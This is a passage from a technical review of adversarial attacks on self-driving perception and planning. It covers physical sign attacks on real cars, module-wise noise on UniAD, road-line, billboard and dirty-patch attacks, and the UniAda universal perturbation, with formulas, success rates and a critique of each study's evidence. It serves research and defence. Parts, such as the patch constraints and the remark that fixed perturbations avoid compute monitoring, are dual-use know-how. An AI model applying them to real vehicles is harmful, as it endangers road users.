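*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how far such results generalise. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and reproduced the three stop-sign attacks from the simulator study. Because the cars' software is closed, they computed the patterns on public detectors and relied on transfer.

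The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, source model, car and sign, with three runs each. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, but neither hid a speed-limit sign from it.

The researchers suggest that a feature they call spatial memorisation may be the cause. They showed four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still acted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed every time the car might detect it. If the car has ten chances to detect the sign and the attack has a 90% chance of success each time, the car misses the sign only 35% of the time. An attack that invents a sign needs to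 succeed only once, so a 10% chance at each of ten moments gives it a 65% chance overall. When the researchers rescored earlier hiding attacks on this basis, some with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

Memorisation does not explain the results on the cars very well, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the car that the attackers fooled had it. The attacks probably failed more because they did not transfer to the cars. The tests also took place at 5 mph on a parking roof, where a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with under four seconds at 30 mph, so the software had many more chances to see the sign. An attack counted as successful if the car displayed no sign to the driver, so even the two that worked do not show that a car would have driven through a junction.

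### Aiming at the manoeuvre

A modular stack makes yes-or-no decisions between the pixels and the planned path, which stop an attacker from usefully following the gradient from the path back to the pixels. A detector may report a sign at 51% confidence and nothing at 49%, and the tracker then counts the frames in which the sign was reported. Small changes to the pixels usually change neither the report nor the count, so the gradient of the path is zero almost everywhere. The attacker has to lower the detector's confidence instead and hope that the car responds. The redesigned stop-sign attack worked better because its designers added knowledge of braking and tracking by hand.

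Training UniAD requires a gradient through nearly all of its modules, and an attacker with white-box access can use that gradient to find which pixels move the path to the left. The gradient makes the attack easier to compute, but it is not itself a weakness in the driving, because a perturbation found by trial and error would do the same damage without it.

*RobustE2E* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on end-to-end models, gives direct evidence that targeting the plan makes an attack more effective. It added noise to UniAD at one point at a time, computed to damage either a nearby task, such as tracking, or the final plan. Noise aimed at the nearby task raised the error in forecasting other cars' movements by 2.32 metres on average, compared with 0.19 metres for noise aimed at the plan. Yet the noise aimed at the plan did more harm to the planned path, so an engineer who monitored the forecasts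 would see little sign of the more dangerous attack.

A University of Waterloo thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, comes closest to a direct comparison. It studies a simulated car in which one network marks the lane and another computes the steering from the camera image and the marked lane. Attacks on the steering network quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane network needed much larger budgets for a similar effect. Random noise of the same size as the steering attack had a negligible effect. But because the steering network also receives the camera image, it resembles a small end-to-end model inside a modular one. The result supports attacking close to the output, but it does not settle whether modular or end-to-end designs are safer.

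An end-to-end model may also resist attacks better than a modular stack. A modular stack usually reduces each moving object to a box and a label, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out, and the planner cannot recover what the box leaves out. If the detector misses a stop sign, a learned planner might still react to the stop line or to other cars slowing down. *RobustE2E* makes a similar argument about redundancy between tasks. Under its attacks, UniAD's average planning error rose from 1.08 to 1.72 metres, while that of ST-P3, a simpler end-to-end model, rose from 1.58 to 2.88 metres. The paper attributes UniAD's better result to its larger set of cooperating tasks.

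That may be right, but the two models differ in much more than the number of tasks, and ST-P3 planned worse even without an attack. UniAD's modules also share one bird's-eye view built from the same camera images. If a perturbation corrupts that view, they all receive the same bad information, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. Two separately trained detectors in a modular stack might be less likely to fail together.

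Extra sensors such as lidar may also help, but either design can combine them with cameras, so they are not a reason to prefer one architecture. UniAD and ST-P3 both plan from cameras alone. Sahu and colleagues criticise earlier attack studies for leaving out the leading multi-sensor models and for assuming white-box access, which a real attacker would rarely have.

*RobustE2E* concludes from closed-loop tests that the rest of the system amplifies errors, which appears to contradict the stop-sign study, where the rest of the system absorbed them. Its researchers computed a universal perturbation on recorded nuScenes images and added it to every camera view while ST-P3 drove in CARLA. The average driving score fell from 88.2 to 29.5, and in one run the car swayed, veered left and hit an oncoming vehicle.

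Both findings can be true. Stopping at a sign is one decision, and the car can still get it right if it detects the sign in a few frames. Keeping to a lane takes a correct output many times a second, and each small error changes the car's position for the next one. The attackers also had very different powers, since one could print a pattern on a sign and the other could rewrite all the camera images for the whole drive. Using the two results to compare modular and end-to-end systems would therefore mostly measure the difference in those powers.

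*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) still lists the lack of direct comparisons and standard benchmarks among the field's gaps. A fair test would give both systems the same sensors, training data and routes, and give the attacker the same access and budget. It would also let the attacker optimise against each complete system, since attacking only a detector would make the modular system look more robust than it is. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that an attacker with white-box access can more directly compute an input that causes a dangerous manoeuvre when the model is end-to-end.

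### Noise between UniAD's modules

At a CVPR workshop in 2024, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, presented what they described as the first attack research on an end-to-end model made of several modules. Their idea was that the connections between UniAD's modules might be as vulnerable as its camera images. If Mᵢ is a module and Qᵢ₋₁ its input, the attacked model computes

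Qᵢ = Mᵢ( Qᵢ₋₁ + Nᵢ₋₁ ),

where N is the added noise. The noise enters in five places: the camera images, the features of tracked road users, the map features, the forecasts of how road users will move, and the query that represents the self-driving car itself. The team left the occupancy forecast alone because UniAD uses it only in the final correction of the path, and no gradient runs through that step.

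The attack starts with random noise in all five places and runs the model through to the plan. It then adds up the errors of the five tasks, subtracts a penalty for the size of the noise,

L = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occ + L_plan − Σ σᵢ‖Nᵢ‖₂,

and works backwards to update all the noise at once. The update is a PGD step of size ε/√k, where k is the number of repetitions, here ten. With ε = 8 on the images, each step changes a pixel value by about 2.5 levels.

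The researchers compared this attack with two that change only the images, both adapted from work on simple steering models. They ran all three on the nuScenes validation scenes.

| Attack | Tracking score (higher is better) | Forecast error | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 0.73 m | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| One universal perturbation | 0.231 | 1.12 m | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
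| New perturbation per image | 0.008 | 1.42 m | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Module-wise noise | 0.000 | 2.99 m | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The rows show how errors build up. A perturbation computed for each image already destroys tracking almost completely, so further noise can hardly make it worse. But when noise is also added at later stages, the forecast error doubles and the planning error nearly doubles. Each module receives both bad input from the previous one and new noise. *RobustE2E*, which uses a version of the same attack, found that noise in the tracking features alone hurt the plan more than noise in the images alone. The occupancy forecast, which guides the final path correction, also deteriorated badly, even though no noise was added to it directly.

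These are open-loop figures. The planning error is the average distance from the human driver's path over the next three seconds, and a "collision" means that the planned path runs into a recorded obstacle, not that a simulated car crashed. *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark, found that UniAD and VAD ranked in a different order on driving performance than on planning error, although the model with by far the largest planning error also drove worst. A fivefold increase would therefore probably affect driving, but the 0.22 metres added by the universal perturbation might not.

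The comparison also uses unequal budgets. The module-wise attacker gets the full 8 levels on the images and four more places to add noise, so it would be surprising if the attack did no more damage. The required access is hard to imagine outside a laboratory. Someone who can change UniAD's internal features while the car is driving could more simply overwrite the planned path, without needing a gradient. The attack is more useful as a stress test that shows where errors grow.

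Attacking the summed losses of all five tasks may not be the most efficient way to disrupt the plan, because part of the noise goes into causing map and tracking errors that the planner may ignore. *RobustE2E* uses the sum because it damages all the tasks fairly evenly, which suits a benchmark of the whole model but is unnecessary for an attacker who only wants to cause a crash.

The internal noise has no appearance, so people cannot judge how visible it is. Researchers can show people a change of 8 levels in an image, but not a change of 8 in a feature that describes a tracked car. There may be no image that would produce the altered features.

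The numerical budget for feature noise is arbitrary. Suppose an engineer multiplies the features in one layer by ten and divides the weights applied to them by ten. The model drives exactly as before, but noise of a given size now has a tenth of its former effect. Using the same budget for pixels and features therefore does not make the attack equally subtle in both. *RobustE2E* states that no empirical guideline exists for the size of feature noise, and applies the image budget to every stage.

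That budget is 0.2, and even for the images its meaning depends on the scale. It would be 51 grey levels, and clearly visible, if it is a fraction of the full range, but less than a single step in an ordinary image file if it is a number of grey levels. The damage to UniAD was milder than in the workshop attack at 8 levels, which suggests that the smaller value is more likely.

### Adversarial training for a model with many parts

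Later in 2024, an overlapping team, Zhang and colleagues, adapted the attack into a defence called module-wise adaptive adversarial training (MA2T). They described it as the first study of adversarial training for end-to-end driving. MA2T perturbs the input images and also injects noise before the individual modules. It computes this noise from the model's overall objective, so the noise targets the combined result instead of one task at a time.

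Training with distorted internal features can be useful even if a real attacker cannot reach those features, because an altered image also sends distorted features to the later modules. A planner trained with noisy tracking features may cope better when the tracker is wrong for any reason. However, training on distortions that look random or that no image could produce may teach the model little about the distortions that images can cause.

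The other part of MA2T adjusts the weights in the training loss. A model with five tasks minimises a sum, Σ wᵢLᵢ, and the tasks have different units and difficulties. If an attack raises the map loss to 10 and the planning loss to 1, equal weights may lead training to reduce mainly the map loss, even though only the plan moves the car. MA2T changes the weights during training based on how much each module's loss has fallen so far. The adjustment accumulates over time, which keeps a single unusual batch of images from changing the priorities.

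Zhang and colleagues tested several end-to-end models on nuScenes and reported gains of 5 to 10% over common forms of adversarial training, under white-box and gray-box attacks. These gains do not measure the improvement over a model with no adversarial training. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, the defended model was also more robust, including to natural corruption of the images. This is stronger evidence than the open-loop gains on nuScenes.

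Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat worse on clean images, which are nearly all that a car sees. In the table, UniAD's collision rate is 0.32% on clean images and 2.27% with a perturbation per image. Suppose a defence lowered the attacked rate by one percentage point and raised the clean rate by only 0.05 percentage points. It would prevent more collisions than it caused only if attackers altered more than about 5% of all the frames the car sees, and attacks on real cars are surely much rarer than that. A defence for a road vehicle therefore has to leave performance on clean images almost unchanged, or bring other benefits such as resistance to rain and glare. This is why the natural-corruption result may matter more than the gains against attackers.

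Later research has moved away from general noise. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested an attack on newer planners that choose among candidate paths. Disturbing only the image features may not change which path these planners choose. One of the planners had been trained on augmented images, which are deliberately varied versions of the training images. On one recorded drive, it resisted a physical patch best, losing 10.2% of its driving score, but it remained highly vulnerable to digital perturbations.

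Models can also fail when the input images are unaltered. Geng and colleagues found that UniAD and VAD both achieved driving scores and completion rates above 0.8 in ordinary simulated traffic, but did markedly worse when a nearby vehicle moved in a deliberately dangerous way. Training with noisy features helps at most indirectly when a planner sees the other car clearly but responds badly to it.

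*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (October 2026) applies adversarial training to that problem. It first trains a simpler, differentiable substitute to imitate a camera-based end-to-end planner. It then uses the substitute's gradient to move the surrounding traffic so that the planner is likely to fail, and trains the planner on the resulting scenes as realistic video. The paper claims to be the first to use such a substitute to generate attacks for training the planner it imitates. As with other transfer attacks, a scene that makes the substitute fail may not make the original planner fail, and even a scene that does may not work on other planners. The method also trains the planner on dangerous traffic that is really there, so there is no particular reason to expect it to protect against perturbations that change how the road looks to the model.

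## Painted lines, billboards and road patches

An attacker needs access to the car's computer to add noise to UniAD's images or features, but only needs access to the road or roadside to change the scene in front of the camera. For that change to be inconspicuous, drivers and pedestrians have to mistake it for something ordinary, such as a skid mark, an advertisement or a road repair.

This changes the optimisation problem. The attacker no longer has to keep every |δᵢ| below ε, and instead solves

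maximise f(δ, l) over patterns δ in S and locations l in L,

where f scores the resulting drive. S is the set of patterns the attacker may use and L the set of places to put them. A black line on grey asphalt can change the pixels it covers by 50 or 100 grey levels, far more than the usual ε, while the rest of the image stays the same. S has to contain only patterns that would pass as ordinary, and researchers mostly decide that by their own judgement.

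### Black lines on a simulated road

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) required an attack to change the physical environment, be simple to carry out, look unsuspicious, and have a physical effect such as a lane violation or crash. They chose black lines on the road, arguing that these resemble tyre marks and would confuse few human drivers, but they did not test this on people. They also call the patterns "conspicuous", which is compatible with their argument because a driver can see a line clearly and ignore it.

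In their extended study, Boloor and colleagues mainly attacked Codevilla's command-following model in CARLA. Two numbers, position and rotation, describe a single painted line of fixed length and width. A parallel pair takes a third number for the gap, and a pair that need not be parallel requires four. The team also attacked a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), which was easier to attack. Some patterns worked on both models.

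Each simulated drive took 20 to 40 seconds, and a grid search over the four-number version would have needed 12,960 drives per scenario. The team used Bayesian optimisation instead. It fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the patterns already tried. For any untried pattern, this model predicts a score μ and an uncertainty σ, on the assumption that similar patterns score similarly. The search then picks the pattern with the highest expected improvement (EI) over the best score so far, y_max:

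EI = (μ − y_max) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − y_max) / σ.

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 10. A pattern with a predicted score of 10.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.20. A pattern with a predicted score of 9 and an uncertainty of 2 has an expected improvement of 0.40, so the search tries it first, even though it will probably score lower.

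The researchers tested 400 random patterns per scenario, then 600 chosen this way. They compared the signed and absolute steering objectives with a third, which measures how far the car strays from its normal path. The table gives the share of the 600 guided drives in which the car left its lane, with the share that ended in a collision in brackets.

| Objective | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
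|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of signed steering angles | 81.8% (0%) | 1.0% (0%) | 27.8% (9.5%) |
| Distance from normal path | 35.4% (0%) | 76.2% (2.5%) | 42.8% (24.0%) |
| Sum of absolute steering differences | 99.8% (0%) | 77.3% (7.5%) | 100% (95.2%) |

Using the signed sum almost never produced a successful attack on the straight road. The model had learned to recover from being off-centre, so it steered back when the lines pushed the car to one side. These two movements cancelled in the signed sum, whereas absolute differences count both.

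Boloor and colleagues conclude that turns, especially right turns, are more vulnerable than straight driving. Results from the most effective objective support this for lane departures, and right turns led to by far the most collisions. But the path objective produced more successful attacks on the straight road than on either turn, and no attack on a left turn caused a collision. Because the search keeps returning to the kinds of pattern that have already worked, the percentages are not the probability that a given line would make a car crash.

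Turns may be harder partly because a model that holds the wheel still regardless of the scene soon leaves the lane on a bend, whereas on a straight road it does fairly well for a while. To find a more specific cause, Boloor and colleagues traced the network's 200 strongest activations in one layer back to the pixels that produced them. In a normal right turn, these were mostly on the double yellow line, and the steering output was +0.58, where positive means right. With black lines on the road, the activations moved to those lines and the output fell to −0.18, close to the −0.24 of a normal left turn, in which the kerb dominated the activations. They infer that the model responded to the black lines as if they were a kerb. This would explain why the car turned the wrong way instead of turning too little, though one scene is thin evidence.

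The hijacking attack had a stricter test of success: the car had to go in the attacker's chosen direction without any infraction. At simulated three-way junctions, the team first gave the model the attacker's command and recorded its steering. They then restored the original command and searched for lines that would reproduce that steering. The attack made the car go straight in 25.9% of drives when the command was to turn right, and in 23.7% when it was to turn left. It made the car turn right in about 14% to 15% of drives. It made the car turn left in 1.4% of drives when the command was to turn right, and in none when it was to go straight.

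### Signs seen from a moving car

A roadside sign may be a few dozen pixels wide when it first comes into view and fill much of the frame as the car passes. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, therefore optimised one printed image Δ over all the frames of a drive:

maximise Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ + pᵢ(Δ)), yᵢ ) over Δ,

where pᵢ projects the billboard into frame i as the camera would see it, and yᵢ is the correct steering. A change that helps in one frame may hurt in another. To reduce such conflicts, each frame can update only the billboard pixels that affect its steering most, and the method generally keeps an update only if the total error rises.

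The team put up a six-by-four-foot billboard, had a person drive past it at 20 mph, and ran a steering model on the video. The average steering error ranged from 4.86° to 26.44°, depending on the weather and the billboard, and was always smaller than the digital tests had predicted. The error exceeded 19.8° in 268 of 900 frames, enough by the paper's calculation to put the car a metre off course within a third of a second.

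That calculation assumes that the car immediately travels in the direction of the steering error. But one of the study's datasets records the angle of the steering wheel, and a car's front wheels typically turn only about a fifteenth as far. If the error is a steering-wheel angle, a car at 20 mph would move sideways by only about 4 cm in that time. It would have to follow the wrong steering for much longer to leave its lane, and the open-loop test cannot show whether the model would have corrected the error before then.

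A billboard also works only if the model uses the roadside part of the image. In the digital tests, the model with the smallest errors, as low as 0.44° in one scene, was trained on images cropped to the road surface. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of its robustness to this cropping.

A billboard can look odd without looking suspicious, because advertisements vary so much. Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *PhysGAN*, set themselves the harder task of making a sign that looks like the advertisement it replaces. One network generates the sign, while another tries to tell it from the original. The generator minimises

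L = L_GAN + λ · L_ADV,

where L_GAN rewards resemblance to the original and L_ADV falls as the steering error grows. Increasing λ favours the attack over the resemblance. The paper describes the signs as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but bases this on the pictures and not on a test with viewers.

In the physical test, the errors were larger in the later frames. With an Apple advertisement, the error averaged 3.2° over the first ten of 20 frames and 11.2° over the last ten. With a McDonald's advertisement, it rose from 1.3° to 8.3°. The researchers had trained the steering model on videos of the same road and sign, which may have made it unusually sensitive to that sign.

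They then had a person drive at 5 mph and steer by the model's computed errors, taking one second for each frame. The car reached the kerb after 10 seconds. This is a crude closed loop, since the car travelled more than two metres on each steering decision. A real system makes many decisions a second, so it would have had more chances to correct itself.

A perturbation can also become less effective once it moves the car, because the camera then views it from positions the attacker may not have planned for. In *DeepManeuver*, von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023) argue that this is why perturbations weaken as the car's state changes. Their method alternates between computing the perturbation and simulating the car's motion, so that later updates fit where the car has gone.

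### A dirty patch in the lane

Openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software that drivers can add to many cars. Its lane-centring function steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, but the driver must be ready to take over. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked this function with a pattern that resembles a stained road repair. They mainly used a version of Openpilot released in December 2019 and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the software.

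That version of Openpilot was only partly end-to-end. A neural network took the camera image and predicted curves for the left lane line, the right lane line and the driving path. Openpilot then averaged the path with the midpoint of the two lines, weighted by the network's confidence, and a conventional controller computed the steering. Engineers wrote the averaging step by hand, and it relies on separately detected lane lines. That is a stronger reason not to call the system end-to-end than the controller is, because the end-to-end model TransFuser also has a controller. Sato and colleagues describe the design as modular. Their attack targets the midpoint of the lane lines, so its success is weaker evidence about models that plan a path without detecting lines first.

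Because openpilot limits how fast the steering can change, an attack on a single frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. To predict the effect over many frames, the researchers took a recorded drive, placed the patch in a top-down view of the road and ran openpilot on the result. They calculated the car's new position from the steering, shifted and rotated the next recorded frame to match, and repeated the process. Gradients cannot pass through the controller, so they optimised the slope of the path it would follow, an objective they call "lane bending".

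The researchers restricted how the patch could look. Its base was the colour of asphalt, and the pattern could add only greys lighter than the base and darker than the lane markings. If the patch covered a marking, they redrew the marking in the same place. The pattern could alter only half of the patch's pixels, and a penalty in the objective discouraged bright ones.

An attack counted as successful if it moved the car sideways far enough to touch the lane line (0.735 metres on a highway, 0.285 metres on a narrower local road) within 2.5 seconds, which the researchers took as a driver's average reaction time. They tested 80 scenarios from real drives in California at three penalty settings, converted here to grey levels.

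| Penalty on brightness | Average change | Largest change | Success rate | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5 levels | 51 levels | 97.5% | 0.90 s |
| Medium | 8 levels | 51 levels | 100% | 0.89 s |
| Weak | 18 levels | 51 levels | 100% | 0.89 s |

The largest change is the same in all three rows, at about six times the common 8/255 budget, so the three patches would count as equally visible under an L∞ limit. Reducing the average change to about a quarter of its original size made the attack fail in only two more of the 80 scenarios.

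Size mattered much more. At the medium setting, a 36-metre patch succeeded in every scenario, a 24-metre patch in about 91%, an 18-metre patch in 82.5% and a 12-metre patch in 66%. When the pattern could cover only about half of the 36-metre area, the success rate was still 93.8%, but at 40% coverage it fell to 76.3%.

Sato and colleagues also tried every white line that fitted within the patch area, on a 20 cm grid, and kept the best. These lines succeeded in 53.75% of scenarios over 36 metres but only 2.5% over 12 metres. The contrast with Boloor's black lines may come from the system attacked, since openpilot uses earlier frames and was trained for real roads, but the tests differ in too many ways to be sure. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) agrees that a drawn line is less effective than a patch, but argues that it is the more serious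 threat because it takes much less effort.

### What drivers would do

Sato and colleagues went online to recruit 100 people with driving experience and asked them to imagine being in a car with lane centring switched on. They showed participants images from one local road, at five moments between three seconds and one second before the attack would succeed, and asked at each whether they would take over. The researchers told participants only that the survey was about road surfaces, and excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road.

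At 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, fewer than 15% of people would have taken over the driving for the two less visible patterns, about the same as for a patch with no pattern. For the most visible pattern, the share was under 20% at that point and rose to just under 25% one second before the attack succeeded.

This is more useful than asking whether people can see the pattern, because a driver who notices a stain and keeps going doesn't interfere with the attack. But it can't show how many people noticed the pattern. It also used still images and imagined driving, and someone in a moving car might react sooner to the first pull of the steering, or might not be looking at the road at all.

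The full patch is 5.4 metres wide and 36 metres long, about 190 square metres, and is wider than a standard highway lane. Passing drivers may assume that a road crew put it there, but the road authority would know that none had. A billboard has a similar weakness, since its owner knows what it is supposed to show. Plausibility therefore depends partly on the viewer's knowledge, which no pixel measure can include.

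A visible pattern gives the attacker an advantage because it survives image processing. Sato and colleagues tried five simple defences, including JPEG compression, blurring and added noise. At settings that left normal driving intact in every scenario, the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios. Stronger settings stopped more attacks but also made openpilot leave its lane on unaltered roads.

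### Evidence from real cars

Researchers at Tencent misled a Tesla Model S into the adjacent lane with a few small stickers on the road. This is the most direct evidence that a marking can redirect a production car, but that stretch of road had no lane lines, and Sato and colleagues point out that lane centring is not designed for such roads. The attack also targeted the lane detection in a car of that time, not an end-to-end planner.

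Sato and colleagues tested the steps of their attack separately and never put the patch on a real road. To test the first step, they printed the road and patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with openpilot's camera. The software output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the intended 23.4°, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch. Under 12 lighting conditions, the angle stayed between about 20° and 25° to the left.

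In the second test, the team drove a 2019 Toyota Camry at about 28 mph and replaced the lane network's output with values recorded in a simulated attack. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones. The lane-departure warning stayed silent because it used the same corrupted lane detection. The forward-collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged. The researchers attribute this to cautious settings that avoid false alarms. Cardboard also reflects radar poorly, so the brake might respond better to a truck or a concrete barrier.

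These tests make a real attack on the 2019 software plausible, but showing that each step works on its own does not guarantee that the whole attack would work. A full-size patch would have to affect a camera looking through the windscreen of a moving car, with dirt, shadows and other traffic on the road.

There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of a painted line, billboard or road patch against an end-to-end model driving a full-size car. Recent studies have instead examined patches on simulated vehicles, and vehicle camouflage against language-based models. There also appears to be no documented use of such an attack outside research. The attack would be hard to deny because the paint would stay on the road and appear in the recordings of every passing car, but an investigator might overlook it by mistaking the paint for a repair.

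## UniAda and one perturbation for a whole drive

A painted line or a billboard is one fixed pattern that has to mislead the model in every frame where the camera sees it. A universal perturbation works the same way inside the camera feed: the attacker computes one faint pattern in advance and adds it to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, coined the term for image classifiers. By their definition, a perturbation δ is universal if

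‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and P( f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − r,

where x is a random image of the kind the model meets, and r is the share of images on which the attack may fail. For a driving model, an error in steering or speed above some threshold takes the place of a changed label.

### What one pattern loses and gains

At a given ε, the best universal perturbation can never do more harm than the best set of per-frame perturbations, because an attacker who can change the pattern in every frame can also keep it the same. In the earlier linear example, a perturbation at ε = 2 moved the steering by 10.6°. Suppose one perturbation must now serve 66 frames, and each input is equally likely to push the steering left or right in any of them. The attacker's best option is to choose, for each input, the direction that works in most frames. Most of these majorities are small, so the average effect falls to about 1.0°.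 If each input instead pushes the same way in 80% of the frames, the effect is 6.3°. A strong universal perturbation therefore exists only if the model responds to different frames in similar ways.

*Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021) compared perturbations computed for each image with a universal one, using end-to-end driving models whose steering output runs from −1 to 1. At ε = 1, the per-image perturbations moved the output by 0.478 on average and the universal one by 0.111, about a quarter as much. Random noise moved it by 0.002.

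Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) appear to have found the opposite in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*. On three steering models, the universal version of one attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images, compared with 91.2% to 99.3% for the per-image version. But that attack penalises large changes without capping them, and the researchers note that the universal perturbations distort the images more, so the higher success rate probably comes from a larger perturbation.

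In return, the attacker has almost nothing to compute while the car is driving. In Deng's tests, the per-image version added 0.10 to 0.24 seconds per frame, a delay of two to five frames at 20 frames per second, and raised the load on the graphics processor by 19% to 35%. The universal version caused no measurable delay and raised the load by about 1%, so software that monitors for unusual computing activity would probably not detect it. How much this matters depends on the model, since Wu and colleagues ran both of their attacks in real time on an ordinary processor.

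A fixed pattern also doesn't flicker, but because it never changes, monitoring software could reveal it by averaging many frames, which blurs the moving scene and leaves the pattern. For a pixel that varies by about 40 levels between unrelated views, averaging 400 views reduces the variation to 2 levels, the size of a perturbation at ε = 2.

### How UniAda computes its perturbation

Most earlier attacks on end-to-end models targeted only steering. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) looked for a universal perturbation that changes steering and acceleration together. The version posted in 2026 describes the same attack as the 2024 journal article, so it should not count as a test of 2026 models.

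For each output i, steering (S) or acceleration (A), the loss on a frame x is

Lᵢ(x, δ) = (1/β) · exp( −(dᵢ/β) · ( fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x) ) ).

The attacker sets dᵢ to +1 or −1 to choose the direction. The loss falls as the output moves in that direction and rises if it moves the other way. The parameter β, which is 2 in the experiments, controls how sharply the loss bends. The slope of the loss is not zero at the unaltered image, so the search needs no random start.

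The exponential also gives more influence to frames whose outputs the perturbation has not yet shifted, which should help the perturbation work on every frame. This effect is mild because the models express steering in radians and acceleration on a scale from 0 to 1, so the shifts are numerically small. A frame whose output has already shifted by 0.5 keeps 78% of its influence.

UniAda adds up the losses over all N frames of a video and solves

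minimise Σₙ [ a_S · L_S(xₙ, δ) + a_A · L_A(xₙ, δ) ] over δ, subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j,

where a_S and a_A are weights that sum to 1. It goes through the video 250 times in random order, five frames at a time. For each batch it averages the gradients, takes a step against the average and clips the perturbation to ε. Unlike PGD, it uses the size of each gradient value as well as the sign, so pixel values with little influence on the driving may change by much less than ε.

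### Balancing steering against acceleration

With fixed equal weights, the output that is easier to move can dominate the search. UniAda adjusts the weights with a method adapted from Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, who developed it for training networks on several tasks at once. The method compares how strongly each output currently shapes the perturbation with how strongly it should, given its progress so far:

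fᵢ = | Nᵢ − N̄ · qᵢ^γ |.

Nᵢ is the average size of the gradient of aᵢLᵢ, and N̄ is the mean of N_S and N_A. To get qᵢ, UniAda divides each output's current loss by its initial loss, then divides that ratio by the average ratio for the two outputs. An output that lags behind the other has a qᵢ above 1, and the exponent γ = 10 magnifies the difference.

In an invented example, both weights are 0.5, and the unweighted gradients have size 4 for steering and 2 for acceleration. The steering loss has fallen to 0.9 of its initial value, while the acceleration loss has not changed.

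1. The weighted sizes are N_S = 2 and N_A = 1, so N̄ = 1.5.
2. The average loss ratio is 0.95, which gives q_S = 0.947 and q_A = 1.053. Raised to the tenth power, these become 0.58 and 1.67.
3. The targets are 1.5 × 0.58 = 0.87 for steering and 1.5 × 1.67 = 2.51 for acceleration. Steering is above its target and acceleration is below.
4. Chen and colleagues treat the targets as constants when they differentiate. On that basis, the slope of f_S with respect to its weight is +4, and that of f_A is −2.
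5. With UniAda's step size of 0.005, a_S falls to 0.48 and a_A rises to 0.51. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.485 and 0.515.

The next step therefore favours acceleration slightly. Because f is an absolute value, the distance from the target doesn't affect the size of the update. The target determines only whether a weight goes up or down.

### Results on three models

Zhang and colleagues used seven simulated videos from CARLA and seven recorded on real roads. They used the simulated videos to test CILR and CILRS, two successors of Codevilla's command-following model that share the same type of image network. CILRS also learns to predict the car's speed. They used the real videos to test MotionTransformer, which takes both the camera image and the optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image is moving. In every test, the attacker wanted the car to steer right and accelerate.

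The table gives the average change in the intended direction, for steering and then for speed. All the methods had the same ε on a given model and could alter the whole image.

| Attack | CILRS, ε = 2 | CILR, ε = 2 | MotionTransformer, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | 29.2°, 22.3 km/h | 25.6°, 19.6 km/h | 3.54°, 11.0 km/h |
| UniAda with equal weights | 22.2°, 21.9 km/h | 22.6°, 17.4 km/h | 3.08°, 1.1 km/h |
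| DeepManeuver (steering only) | 22.6° | 17.0° | 0.61° |
| Iterative attack on each frame | 16.6°, 18.9 km/h | 13.3°, 15.0 km/h | 2.69°, 1.5 km/h |
| FGSM on each frame | 1.0°, 10.8 km/h | 0.7°, 7.4 km/h | 1.10°, −0.4 km/h |

The models output an acceleration command, which Zhang and colleagues converted to km/h to get the speed figures. Their four thresholds for a successful speed attack are 4.6, 13.8, 23.0 and 32.2 km/h, which are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 times 46, so they appear to have multiplied the command by 46 km/h. If so, the 22.3 km/h for CILRS means that the command rose by about half its range, but no car in the test actually drove 22 km/h faster.

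On CILRS, UniAda changed the steering by more than 3.5° in 96.3% of images and by more than 28° in 45.4%. The change exceeded 3.5° in 90.5% of images on CILR but only 33.5% on MotionTransformer. About 5% of MotionTransformer's images had changes of more than 28°, and these contributed at least 1.5° of its 3.54° average error. DeepManeuver pushed the same share of images past 28°, so these images were probably easy to disturb by any method.

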